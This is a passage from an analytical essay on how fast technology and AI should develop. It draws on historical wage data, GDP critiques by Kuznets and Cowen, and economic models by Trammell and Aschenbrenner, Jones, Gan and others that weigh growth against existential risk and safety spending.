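| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages stagnated when output per worker was growing slowly, and they recovered when it was growing faster. Allen thinks the cause was a lag in investment. Inventions did little to raise output without new machines, factories, and houses for people moving to the towns. Workers had nothing left to save, so the money came from capitalists and landlords. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and the people who received them invested part of them. By the middle of the century, there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

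In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts uses newer output estimates and thinks the pause was much milder. He finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose 43.9% and real earnings 27.1%, while labour's share of national income fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%. Other historians are more optimistic. For 1780 to 1840, Gregory Clark puts the rise in real earnings at 46.5%, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35%, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage series convincing.

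Crafts thinks the main problem was that productivity grew too slowly. Britain's population growth rate roughly tripled, from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% in the next fifty years. He estimates that if wages had responded to population growth as they did in earlier centuries, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose slightly. If he is right, faster technological progress would have made most British workers better off.

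When machines made yarn cheap, demand for weaving boomed, and a handloom weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their pay had shrunk about 5% a year for 25 years while the country's total output grew by less than 2% a year, so the national growth rate gave almost no indication of how fast their lives were changing.

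South Korea and China grew about 7% to 10% a year for decades. At those rates an economy grows 40% to 60% in five years, so if GDP is the measure, their institutions had far more change to keep up with than Britain's did. Both countries went through great upheaval as millions of people left farms for crowded, polluted cities. But in his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, Joseph Stiglitz writes that poverty fell markedly throughout East Asia during this rapid growth.

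One likely reason is that this was catch-up growth, so other countries had already learned what could go wrong. Another is policy. Stiglitz credits East Asian governments with deliberately protecting social cohesion and investing in their people. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation* describes how Chinese authorities have recently held back driverless cars, partly because millions of people drive taxis for a living. They have pushed automation much harder in factories and elder care, where workers are becoming scarce.

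East Asia had both advantages at once, so the comparison can't establish which mattered more. But East Asia's experience does show that a society can bear 10% growth, at least when other countries have already tried the technology.

Change can be too fast even when the economy is shrinking, as in Russia in the 1990s. Stiglitz argues that the country rushed into a market economy before its government had built the laws and institutions that markets need. Output fell by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2% to nearly 50%. Anyone judging the pace of change by GDP would have seen a deep recession rather than an abrupt transformation.

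### Whether AI could speed up the response

Response time is fixed in the lag formula, but AI might shorten it. AI systems could draft regulations, check claims, forecast a policy's effects and help rivals verify that each is keeping an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. They worry because human thought and many institutional schedules would not speed up with the technology.

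MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

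The lag formula can allow for this by splitting the response time into H years of work that only people can do and A years of work that AI can do s times faster:

L = H + A/s.

Suppose a problem doubles every year and responding to it used to take five years, during which it grew 32-fold. AI now does its part of the response ten times faster. If only one of the five years was human work that AI can't speed up, the response now takes 1.4 years and the problem grows 2.6-fold. If three of the years were human work, the response takes 3.2 years and the problem grows ninefold. Even if AI did its part instantly, the problem would still grow eightfold. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the response time is human work that AI can't speed up.

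Some of what looks like H is only habit or law. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration had to give 15 days' public notice before its meeting on the first vaccine, and held the meeting almost a month after the trial results came out. Legislators could shorten such notice periods for emergencies. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models, a problem their governments could fix. Other delays are harder to shorten. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, voters usually wait years to replace a leader, and a minister who has never thought about AI can't develop good judgement about it within days.

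Some agreements also have a deadline that working faster can't postpone. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will build superintelligent AI first, each has a reason to promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. The winner will no longer have that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start now on the work that takes longest, since a treaty signed before the crisis doesn't have to be negotiated during it.

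They claim only that a century of progress in a decade would be harder to manage than the same progress at the usual pace, not that it would be worse. The shortest deadlines also don't always come from general acceleration. In the real missile crisis, the deadlines came from warships and nuclear weapons, while the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate for the period.

Their suggestions for slowing down include mandatory safety tests before release, and having one country build a large enough lead that it can go slowly through the fastest years. They also suggest speeding up some AI research today. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI systems to find all at once later, and progress in the fastest years will be slower. Nardo's cap is also meant to give people more time to adjust, but it would have the opposite effect on those years. It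 counts better algorithms towards the limit, so it would slow today's research and leave more of the improvements to be found later.

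## When faster development raises or lowers total risk

Slowing development gives people longer to respond to each new technology, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to existing dangers. A nuclear war, for example, could start even in a year when nobody invents anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine how the speed of development affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, which can differ a good deal from the chance that one happens soon.

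### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative risk, X, which determines the chance of survival:

X = ∫ δ dt

chance of survival = e^(−X)

At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, cumulative risk X is 0.1 after a century, and the chance of surviving that long is about 90%. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and of surviving ten thousand years about 1 in 22,000. X can be greater than 1 because it isn't a probability. An X of 2, for example, means a 13.5% chance of survival.

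So even a small hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually if it never falls. For humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely, the hazard must approach zero, and quickly enough. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, it still adds up to infinity. If it falls in proportion to 1/t², the sum is finite. Anyone who thinks that today's risk is high and that humanity could still have a very long future must therefore believe that the danger is temporary, a view that Carl Sagan summed up by saying we live in a "time of perils". (Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. They cite an estimate that these have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year.)

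### Passing through dangerous technology

State risk lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. A world that knows how to build nuclear weapons, but has no reliable defence against them, faces some chance of nuclear war every year. If all risk is of this kind, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, so the risk can be added up level by level instead of year by year:

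X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of development. The hazard is divided by this speed, so a faster society accumulates less risk at each level of technology. Suppose a range of technology levels has a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 50 years to cross, which adds 0.10 to cumulative risk. At twice the speed, crossing it takes 25 years and adds 0.05. Later technologies arrive 25 years sooner, but that doesn't make them more dangerous.

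Faster development can still look riskier to the people living through it. If the hazard was going to climb from 0.1% to 0.3% over 50 years and then fall, doubling the speed brings it to 0.3% after 25 years, instead of about 0.2%. Someone comparing the two worlds in that year would prefer the slower one, although its total risk is higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest in their January 2025 slides that growth may seem dangerous partly because of this illusion.

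If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it, but a permanent one might. For example, suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount every year, the hazard falls like 1/t and civilisation eventually ends, but if the level of technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t² and civilisation may survive.

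Returning the world to an earlier state doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns it to its condition in 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that if the world is still near the bottom of a very high peak of risk, it might be better to stay there. In this model, staying rules out surviving forever, but it may be better for how long civilisation can expect to last. A society that stops at a hazard of 0.01% a year lasts 10,000 years on average. One that crosses a peak with a cumulative risk of 2 has a 13.5% chance of an indefinitely long future and an 86.5% chance of destroying itself, perhaps within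 a century or two. Stopping is therefore better for people who care mainly about the next few generations, and crossing is better only for someone who gives enormous weight to the distant future. The slides include concern for the short term as a possible reason to slow technology down.

### Danger from inventing things

Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, as when a virology laboratory creates a new strain or engineers switch on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may destroy whoever draws it. A society that stopped inventing would face no transition risk.

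In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this hazard rises with the speed of development to the power ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

δ = f(A) × (dA/dt)^ζ

The function f(A) allows some discoveries to be more dangerous than others. Dividing by the speed, as before, gives the risk for each unit of technology:

f(A) × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1)

Doubling the speed over a given stretch of technology therefore multiplies its total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

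| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | Half | Half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Half | Same |
| 2 | 4 times | Half | 2 times |

At ζ = 0, speed doesn't affect the yearly hazard, and all risk is state risk. Faster development only shortens the time people spend in danger.

At ζ = 1, each invention carries a fixed risk, whatever else is happening at the time, so faster development can bring a catastrophe sooner but doesn't make one more likely. Jones compares this kind of development to Russian roulette. Someone who plays six rounds in an hour, spinning the cylinder each time, is in no more danger than someone who plays six rounds in a week.

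At ζ = 2, inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together. An inspector who can properly check two new laboratories a year may check them all poorly if there are four. If regulators and safety researchers respond too slowly, that is a reason to expect ζ to be above 1. It could also be below 1 if several experiments share the same precautions.

Much of the disagreement about speed could be restated as a disagreement about ζ, but there have been no existential catastrophes from which to estimate it. Smaller accidents might provide some evidence, though ζ may be quite different for laboratory leaks than for AI.

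### Why stopping differs from slowing down

Slowing down only delays each new level of technology, whereas a society that stops never reaches the levels beyond. If all risk comes from invention, stopping is the safest choice for any ζ above zero, because the hazard falls to nothing. Slowing down, however, may not reduce total risk. At ζ = 1, people make the same discoveries and run the same total risk over a longer period. At ζ = 0.5, halving the speed raises the risk of a given stretch of technological development by 41%, and quartering it doubles the risk.

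If there is any state risk, stopping development forever makes catastrophe eventually certain, because the hazard stays constant. Slowing down too much can have the same result. With the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, civilisation has no chance of lasting indefinitely unless technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. The growth rate can still decline, since at t⁵ it is 5% a year after a century and 0.5% after a thousand years. But technology that improves by only a fixed amount each year grows too slowly.

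A temporary pause postpones the risks of new inventions until development restarts, while state risk continues throughout. A pause can therefore lower total risk only if people use it to make something safer, or if they develop technology more carefully afterwards.

### A safest growth rate

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. A simple illustration, which is not from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, shows how they might combine. Let g be the growth rate of technology, and let the annual hazard be

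a + b·g²

The first term is state risk. The second is transition risk with ζ = 2. If technology grows at a rate g, each unit of growth in log technology takes 1/g years, so the risk per unit is

a/g + b·g

The first part falls as growth speeds up, and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −a/g² + b, to zero gives the safest rate:

g = √(a/b)

At that rate, the two parts are equal. If a is 0.001 (a state risk of 0.1% a year) and b is 1, the safest growth rate is 3.2% a year. If b is 0.1 instead, it is 10% a year. The table gives the chance of catastrophe each time technology doubles.

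| Growth of technology per year | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 3.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 19.0% | 2.3% |

Growth of 30% is about four times as dangerous as growth of 2% if b = 1, but safer if b = 0.1. Nobody has measured the ratio of a to b, and it would be hard to infer until growth accelerated. At 2% growth, transition risk adds 0.04% a year to the hazard if b = 1 and 0.004% if b = 0.1, and both are small compared with a state risk of 0.1%.

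If ζ is 1 or less, there is no safest rate, because faster growth always reduces total risk. Otherwise, the safest rate is zero when a is zero and rises as a increases, so people who think the world is already very dangerous have, other things equal, a stronger reason to hurry. The rate in the equation, g, is the growth rate of technology, which real GDP growth may track badly.

In the abstract of the December revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate, raising consumption does not conflict with reducing cumulative risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

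The 2024 draft was mostly about whether accelerating would raise or lower risk, and it called the conflict between growth and survival "typically illusory". The revision makes a more limited claim, since the conflict can be real above the safest rate. This seems better. Someone who wants faster growth still has to show that the world is below the safest rate, which is fairly easy to believe at today's 2% or 3% growth and much harder at 30%.

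### How wealth could make the world safer

These calculations don't give any reason to expect the hazard ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Economists have found a similar pattern with pollution, which often gets worse as poor countries industrialise and improves once people are rich enough to care about clean air. This pattern is called a Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets.

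In the model, technology A is the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it, so consumption is Ax. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous methods of production, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and people consume all of the gain, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption the same and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which is a half. Technology makes the world more dangerous by itself, but it also gives people the means to make it safer. This works only if β is larger than α.

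An imaginary planner chooses x at every moment, weighing the benefit of consuming more against the risk of losing the future. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is less valuable, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner starts to cut x and the hazard falls.

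Whether the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to survive depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. If γ is above 1, the total gain from consuming more has a ceiling, and the planner eventually cuts the hazard exponentially, so civilisation may survive. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only like 1/t, where t is time, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level. In both cases catastrophe is certain in the end, even though the planner is doing exactly what people want. The paper uses a γ of 1.5, a typical figure in macroeconomics.

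Faster near-term growth also reduces risk by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to be careful. And if people expect a richer future, they have more to protect, so they are more careful even before it arrives. Making society richer has much the same effect on safety policy as making people more patient.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, technology grows 2% a year, and the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely, starting from today, is about 65%. If technology suddenly leaped ten years ahead, cumulative risk would fall by 0.011 and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

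In this model, a ten-year leap is worth exactly as much as removing all existential risk for the next ten years. Such a large change reduces total risk only slightly because over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, when the hazard declines by less than half a percent a year. A lasting change in growth or policy would matter much more than a single leap. The 65% isn't a forecast, since the authors chose several of the values to make the curve easy to see.

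The planner also sacrifices much more for safety than any real government does. By the paper's formulas, the planner gives up at least 70% of potential consumption within a century of the peak. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a large underestimate of the real sacrifice, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulations. Even so, future governments would have to give up far more than governments do now to match the planner.

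With such a planner, faster development can reduce even transition risk. With the simulation's values of β and γ, briefly doubling the speed at ζ = 2 would cut the risk over that stretch of technology by about a third instead of doubling it. The planner responds to faster invention by spending more on safety, and some of that spending protects against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, works as well for two risky experiments as for one. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and the authors warn that their equation exaggerates how much protection can be shared. The result also holds only after the planner has begun to make sacrifices, about 25 years from now in the simulation, and the 2^(ζ−1) rule applies until then.

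### Will governments behave like the planner?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for a time of perils is weak. He criticised the first draft of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the criticism, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but has three objections to it. The draft treated consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Putting more people to work on safety might not be enough to control those risks. And governments may not choose the policy that is best in the model.

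Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model survives his criticism. It clearly answers the first objection, because the hazard now rises directly with technology, but the second is harder to answer. They require β to be larger than α, which assumes that enough sacrifice will always reduce the danger. They argue that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless people give up almost all consumption, and the speed of growth makes no difference. That explains why they set the other case aside, but it isn't evidence that β is actually larger than α. Even the 2020 draft allowed for the possibility that catastrophe can't be avoided.

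They largely concede the third objection. Their conclusion depends on policy being good, at least eventually, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that it is now far from optimal. For slowing technology to reduce cumulative risk, they say, policy must fail badly enough and for long enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would buy. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* describes how this might happen, with countries building dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. The United States is one of the richest societies in history and also one of the most heavily armed, so wealth alone has not ended this kind of rivalry.

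The hazard may also fall for reasons unrelated to wealth. Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, argues that a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would no longer face surprises from new technology and could build defences against all the dangers it knew about. He puts the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. Another commenter, replying to a similar claim about AI, says that expecting almost no risk for the rest of time is wishful thinking.

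The model also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. If dangerous technology accelerates while protection improves only at its old pace, faster development can reduce the chance of survival, even to zero. In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe, so the model doesn't support light regulation. The authors distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto might be read as opposing any such restraint.

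### When protection takes time

AI safety research is one protection that may not speed up along with the danger. The economist Li Gan builds this into a model of a single leading AI company in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, operating an AI system creates state risk, which lasts as long as people use the system. Training a stronger system creates transition risk, which depends on how far its abilities advance and not on how fast (ζ = 1). Slowing down therefore leaves transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. But it also gives the company longer to do safety research, and whatever the company learns protects every later system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between knowing more about safety at each level of ability and spending longer at that level.

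The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a month now and will be 5% a month during the last year of development. Waiting a year now adds 0.012 to cumulative risk, but if safety research during that year halves the later hazard, it removes 0.30. Waiting a year after the hazard has reached 5% adds up to 0.60, as much as the final year of development would add without a pause. In this example the company should pause early and then move quickly. Pausing early and pausing late could give the same average speed of development but very different levels of risk.

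In Gan's main strategy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then begins the full-speed development it would otherwise have started immediately. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves more for safety. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. One version of the delayed strategy reduces that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

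These figures come from a model fitted to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measured risks. They also depend on how much a month of safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The scenario limits the delay to 12 months so that a rival can't take the lead, and requires the hazard to stay near or below 1% a month. Without any safety research, the final AI model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit. To meet both conditions, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

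Developers can do more safety research without slowing down. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research and uses most of it early. Every new model still arrives on its original date, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

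## What faster growth is worth

Whether customers lose too much from the delay in Gan's model depends on what they would have used the AI for. Simon Kuznets, who led the first official estimates of American national income, thought that anyone who set a growth target should have to say what the growth would be for.

### Growth of what, and for what

Simon Kuznets wrote in The New Republic in 1962, "Goals for more growth should specify more growth of what and for what" (quoted in *Simon Kuznets*, a collection of his remarks). He had been cautious about national income figures from the beginning. He was in full charge of the estimates and text of the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* recalls that he used that report to warn Congress that it could hardly infer a nation's welfare from its income. Another passage, quoted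 by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, says that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off only if many other conditions hold.

Three years later, in a comment on *Concepts of National Income*, Kuznets (1937) went further. He explained that the existing estimates treat something as productive if it fetches a price on a legal market, and he wanted economists to produce a second set that left out whatever did people a disservice. The second set would subtract all spending on armaments, most advertising and much financial speculation. It would also subtract the costs of coping with modern economic life, such as subways and expensive city housing, which he thought might be the most important item.

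GDP includes these things because they meet its definition of a final good. A missile counts because the government is its final user and nobody uses it up in making something else. It counts whether or not it makes anyone better off. *If the GDP Is Up, Why Is America Down?* criticizes GDP for measuring money changing hands without separating costs from gains.

Whether clean-up costs add to GDP can depend, somewhat arbitrarily, on who pays them. Suppose a factory makes $10 million of paint and poisons a river, and the town pays a firm $2 million to clean the water. GDP rises by $12 million, although people end up with only the paint and a river as clean as before. If the factory pays for the cleaning and sells its paint at the same price, GDP rises by only $10 million, because the cleaning is a cost of making paint, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Kuznets thought that much of what city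 dwellers buy is similarly a cost of earning a living, such as the subway fares they pay to get to work.

The Second World War helped to defeat Kuznets's proposal. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle as saying that welfare was a peacetime luxury. The American government needed to know how much the economy could produce, including armaments, and a figure that left them out would have shown rearmament as a fall in output. According to *Intermediate Goods and Duplication*, the Commerce Department developed its accounts during the war to help maximise war production. Kuznets and the department's economists were still arguing in 1948 about what the accounts were for.

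His version would also have been hard to agree on, because an army that deters an invasion protects what people own, and some advertisements tell them about a better medicine. Kuznets admitted that he was replacing one idea of what is productive with another. He made a similar choice in *Modern Economic Growth* (Kuznets, 1971), where he defined growth as a long-term rise in a country's capacity to supply increasingly diverse goods, based on advancing technology and the changes in institutions and beliefs that it requires. A small country that gets rich by exporting its minerals doesn't fit that definition, however fast its income rises.

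Subtracting harmful goods would make national income a better guide to welfare, but not a much better guide to danger. If a laboratory spent $1 million on creating a virus that could kill a billion people, Kuznets's total would be only $1 million lower than GDP. A weapon's price reflects what it costs to make, which may have little to do with how much damage it can do.

### Tyler Cowen's case for growth

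The economist Tyler Cowen thinks growth should be one of a society's highest goals. In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that people disagree about almost every other goal, but a much richer society usually does better on most of them. Its people live longer, have more choice about how to spend their time, and can afford more art, science and help for the poor. His case is stronger over long periods because growth compounds. Cowen calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point slower each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. After 200 years, an economy that grows 3% a year is seven times as large as it would have been at 2%.

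This matters more to Cowen than to many economists because he gives the wellbeing of future people, who will inherit the benefits of growth, about as much weight as that of people now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts as much as 131 deaths a century from now, and Cowen thinks a difference in dates alone can't justify that.

He wants to maximise what he calls Wealth Plus, which is broader than GDP because it includes leisure, work done at home and the benefits of a pleasant environment. He sets two constraints. Growth must be sustainable, which rules out a policy that speeds it up for a few decades and then causes society to collapse. Governments must also respect certain human rights almost absolutely, even when violating them would make the economy grow faster.

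Adding these constraints concedes a good deal to Kuznets. Nobody can tell whether growth is sustainable without looking at what the economy produces, because 5% annual growth could come from vaccines or from weapons that will eventually destroy the country. Respecting rights rules out some of the ways to raise growth that Trammell describes, such as forbidding people to work for pay. If the future is long enough, sustainability could also matter far more than faster growth, because slightly slower growth leaves later generations poorer, while a catastrophe could mean that they never exist. Cowen himself asks how to make civilisation more stable as well as how to make it grow.

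He still disagrees with people who prefer to judge each kind of growth separately. Nobody can predict most of the consequences of an invention, and a government that tries to pick only the good inventions may end up protecting established firms. "Choose growth unless there is a clear reason not to" seems a sensible rule for ordinary policy, such as whether to reform a tax or fund a university. It helps much less with a technology that might end civilisation, because the main dispute is then whether growth meets his own constraint of sustainability.

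### How much risk a richer life could justify

The economist Charles Jones puts this dispute into numbers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year that people use it. An imaginary planner decides how long to use it. Another year makes everyone richer by a fraction g, and puts the rest of their lives at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore stop when

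v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A common estimate puts the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. With 40 years left to live, that is $250,000 a year. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, extra consumption matters less as people get richer (diminishing marginal utility), so v rises. How quickly it rises depends on γ. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can become.

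Suppose the AI makes consumption grow 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should stop when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption is multiplied by e (about 2.7), so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With γ at 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 much sooner.

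| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end (start = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

So the planner would either accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or stop within five years, depending on a number economists usually use to describe ordinary saving and spending. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never use the AI, even with logarithmic utility, since v is already above 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

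In this model, the planner's choice depends on the ratio of growth to risk, not on the growth rate alone. An AI that brought 30% growth with a yearly risk of 3% would have the same ratio as one that brought 10% growth with a risk of 1%. The planner would stop at the same level of consumption and accept the same total risk in both cases, but would get there in a third of the time with the faster AI. To decide whether 30% growth is too fast, the planner would have to know how much risk comes with each increase in living standards.

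People would also disagree about the gamble, even if they agreed about the risks. With γ at 2 and a ratio of 10 to 1, someone who consumes twice the American average should refuse to use the AI, because their v is 13. Someone who consumes half the average should accept it until their consumption has tripled, at a total risk of about 11%. But they can't choose separately, because everyone shares the risk of extinction.

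### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones then considers a one-off gamble in which switching on the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. Without AI, consumption would grow 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In the first version of the gamble, the AI raises growth to 10% a year, and in the second it makes consumption infinite immediately.

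If γ is 2, even infinite consumption is worth little more than current American living standards. On a scale where death is 0 and a year of average American life is 6, the ceiling is 7. Going straight to the ceiling would be worth a risk of one in seven if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would gradually raise living standards anyway, and with Jones's discounting it would deliver half of the gain, so the highest acceptable risk is half of one in seven, or about 7%. It is 4.9% for growth of 10% and, by the same formula, 6.3% for growth of 30%.

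The same curve weakens Cowen's argument about compounding. After 200 years, 2% growth would make people 52 times as rich as today, and 3% growth would make them 369 times as rich. With γ at 2, the extra wealth would make a year of life only about 0.2% better, compared with about 20% if utility were logarithmic.

The answer changes when AI also helps people live longer. Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept. Jones calculated the first four columns of results, and the last column applies his formula to an AI that lengthens lives but leaves growth at 2%.

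| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives | 2% growth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% | 25% |

With γ at 2 or 3, almost all of the benefit comes from longer lives. Raising growth from 2% to infinity is worth an extinction risk of a few percent, while doubling lifespans is worth a risk of about 25% even if growth doesn't rise at all. Jones explains that curing a disease and risking extinction can be measured in the same units, since both change people's chance of dying. Extra consumption soon adds little utility. This planner therefore cares far more about what AI produces than about how fast it makes the economy grow.

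Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because there is more to lose. If AI also doubles lifespans, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would live longer too. That result relies partly on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. But in another example, Jones holds births at a million a year for 10,000 years. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million, and the acceptable risk is still close to 50%.

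These high figures are a weak argument for taking such risks with actual AI. The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. The planner also has to accept or refuse everything at once. If researchers could find the cures with safer AI, or wait until safety research had reduced the risk, they would not need to use the dangerous version. Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it.

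### What the planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk the planner would tolerate and how much the planner would pay to reduce it. ("p(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They compare several futures in which AI can do all economically valuable work and then takes over the main decisions. In the best of these, the AI shares human goals, and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware and robots accumulate. They put the growth of computing power at 20–30% a year. In the worst, humans die out, either at once or later, perhaps after the AI gains a new ability.

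Growiec and Prettner find that if utility has a ceiling, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent even a small chance of extinction. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer never to build the AI. Faster growth can't change this much, because it only brings people to the ceiling sooner. Without a ceiling, a rich enough future can outweigh the risk of extinction, but the planner would still pay very large sums for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, and think they may understate the problem because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people.

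Their conclusion about spending holds with or without a ceiling. Their suggestion that the planner might give up AI is less secure, because it depends on how high the ceiling is and on what AI would provide. They write that only unlimited utility can overturn their main result, but judging by Jones's figures, longer lives might also justify a large risk.

A ceiling also may not exist. Jones prefers one because, without it, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. That is a reasonable objection to logarithmic utility, but it doesn't prove that γ is 2. Economists estimate γ from choices between familiar levels of income, which don't include being 50 or 350 times as rich as an American is today. New goods might also raise the ceiling, as they do in Trammell's model, even though more of the old goods can't. Growth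 would then be worth more, but mainly because of the new goods people had invented.

### Bringing the future forward by a year

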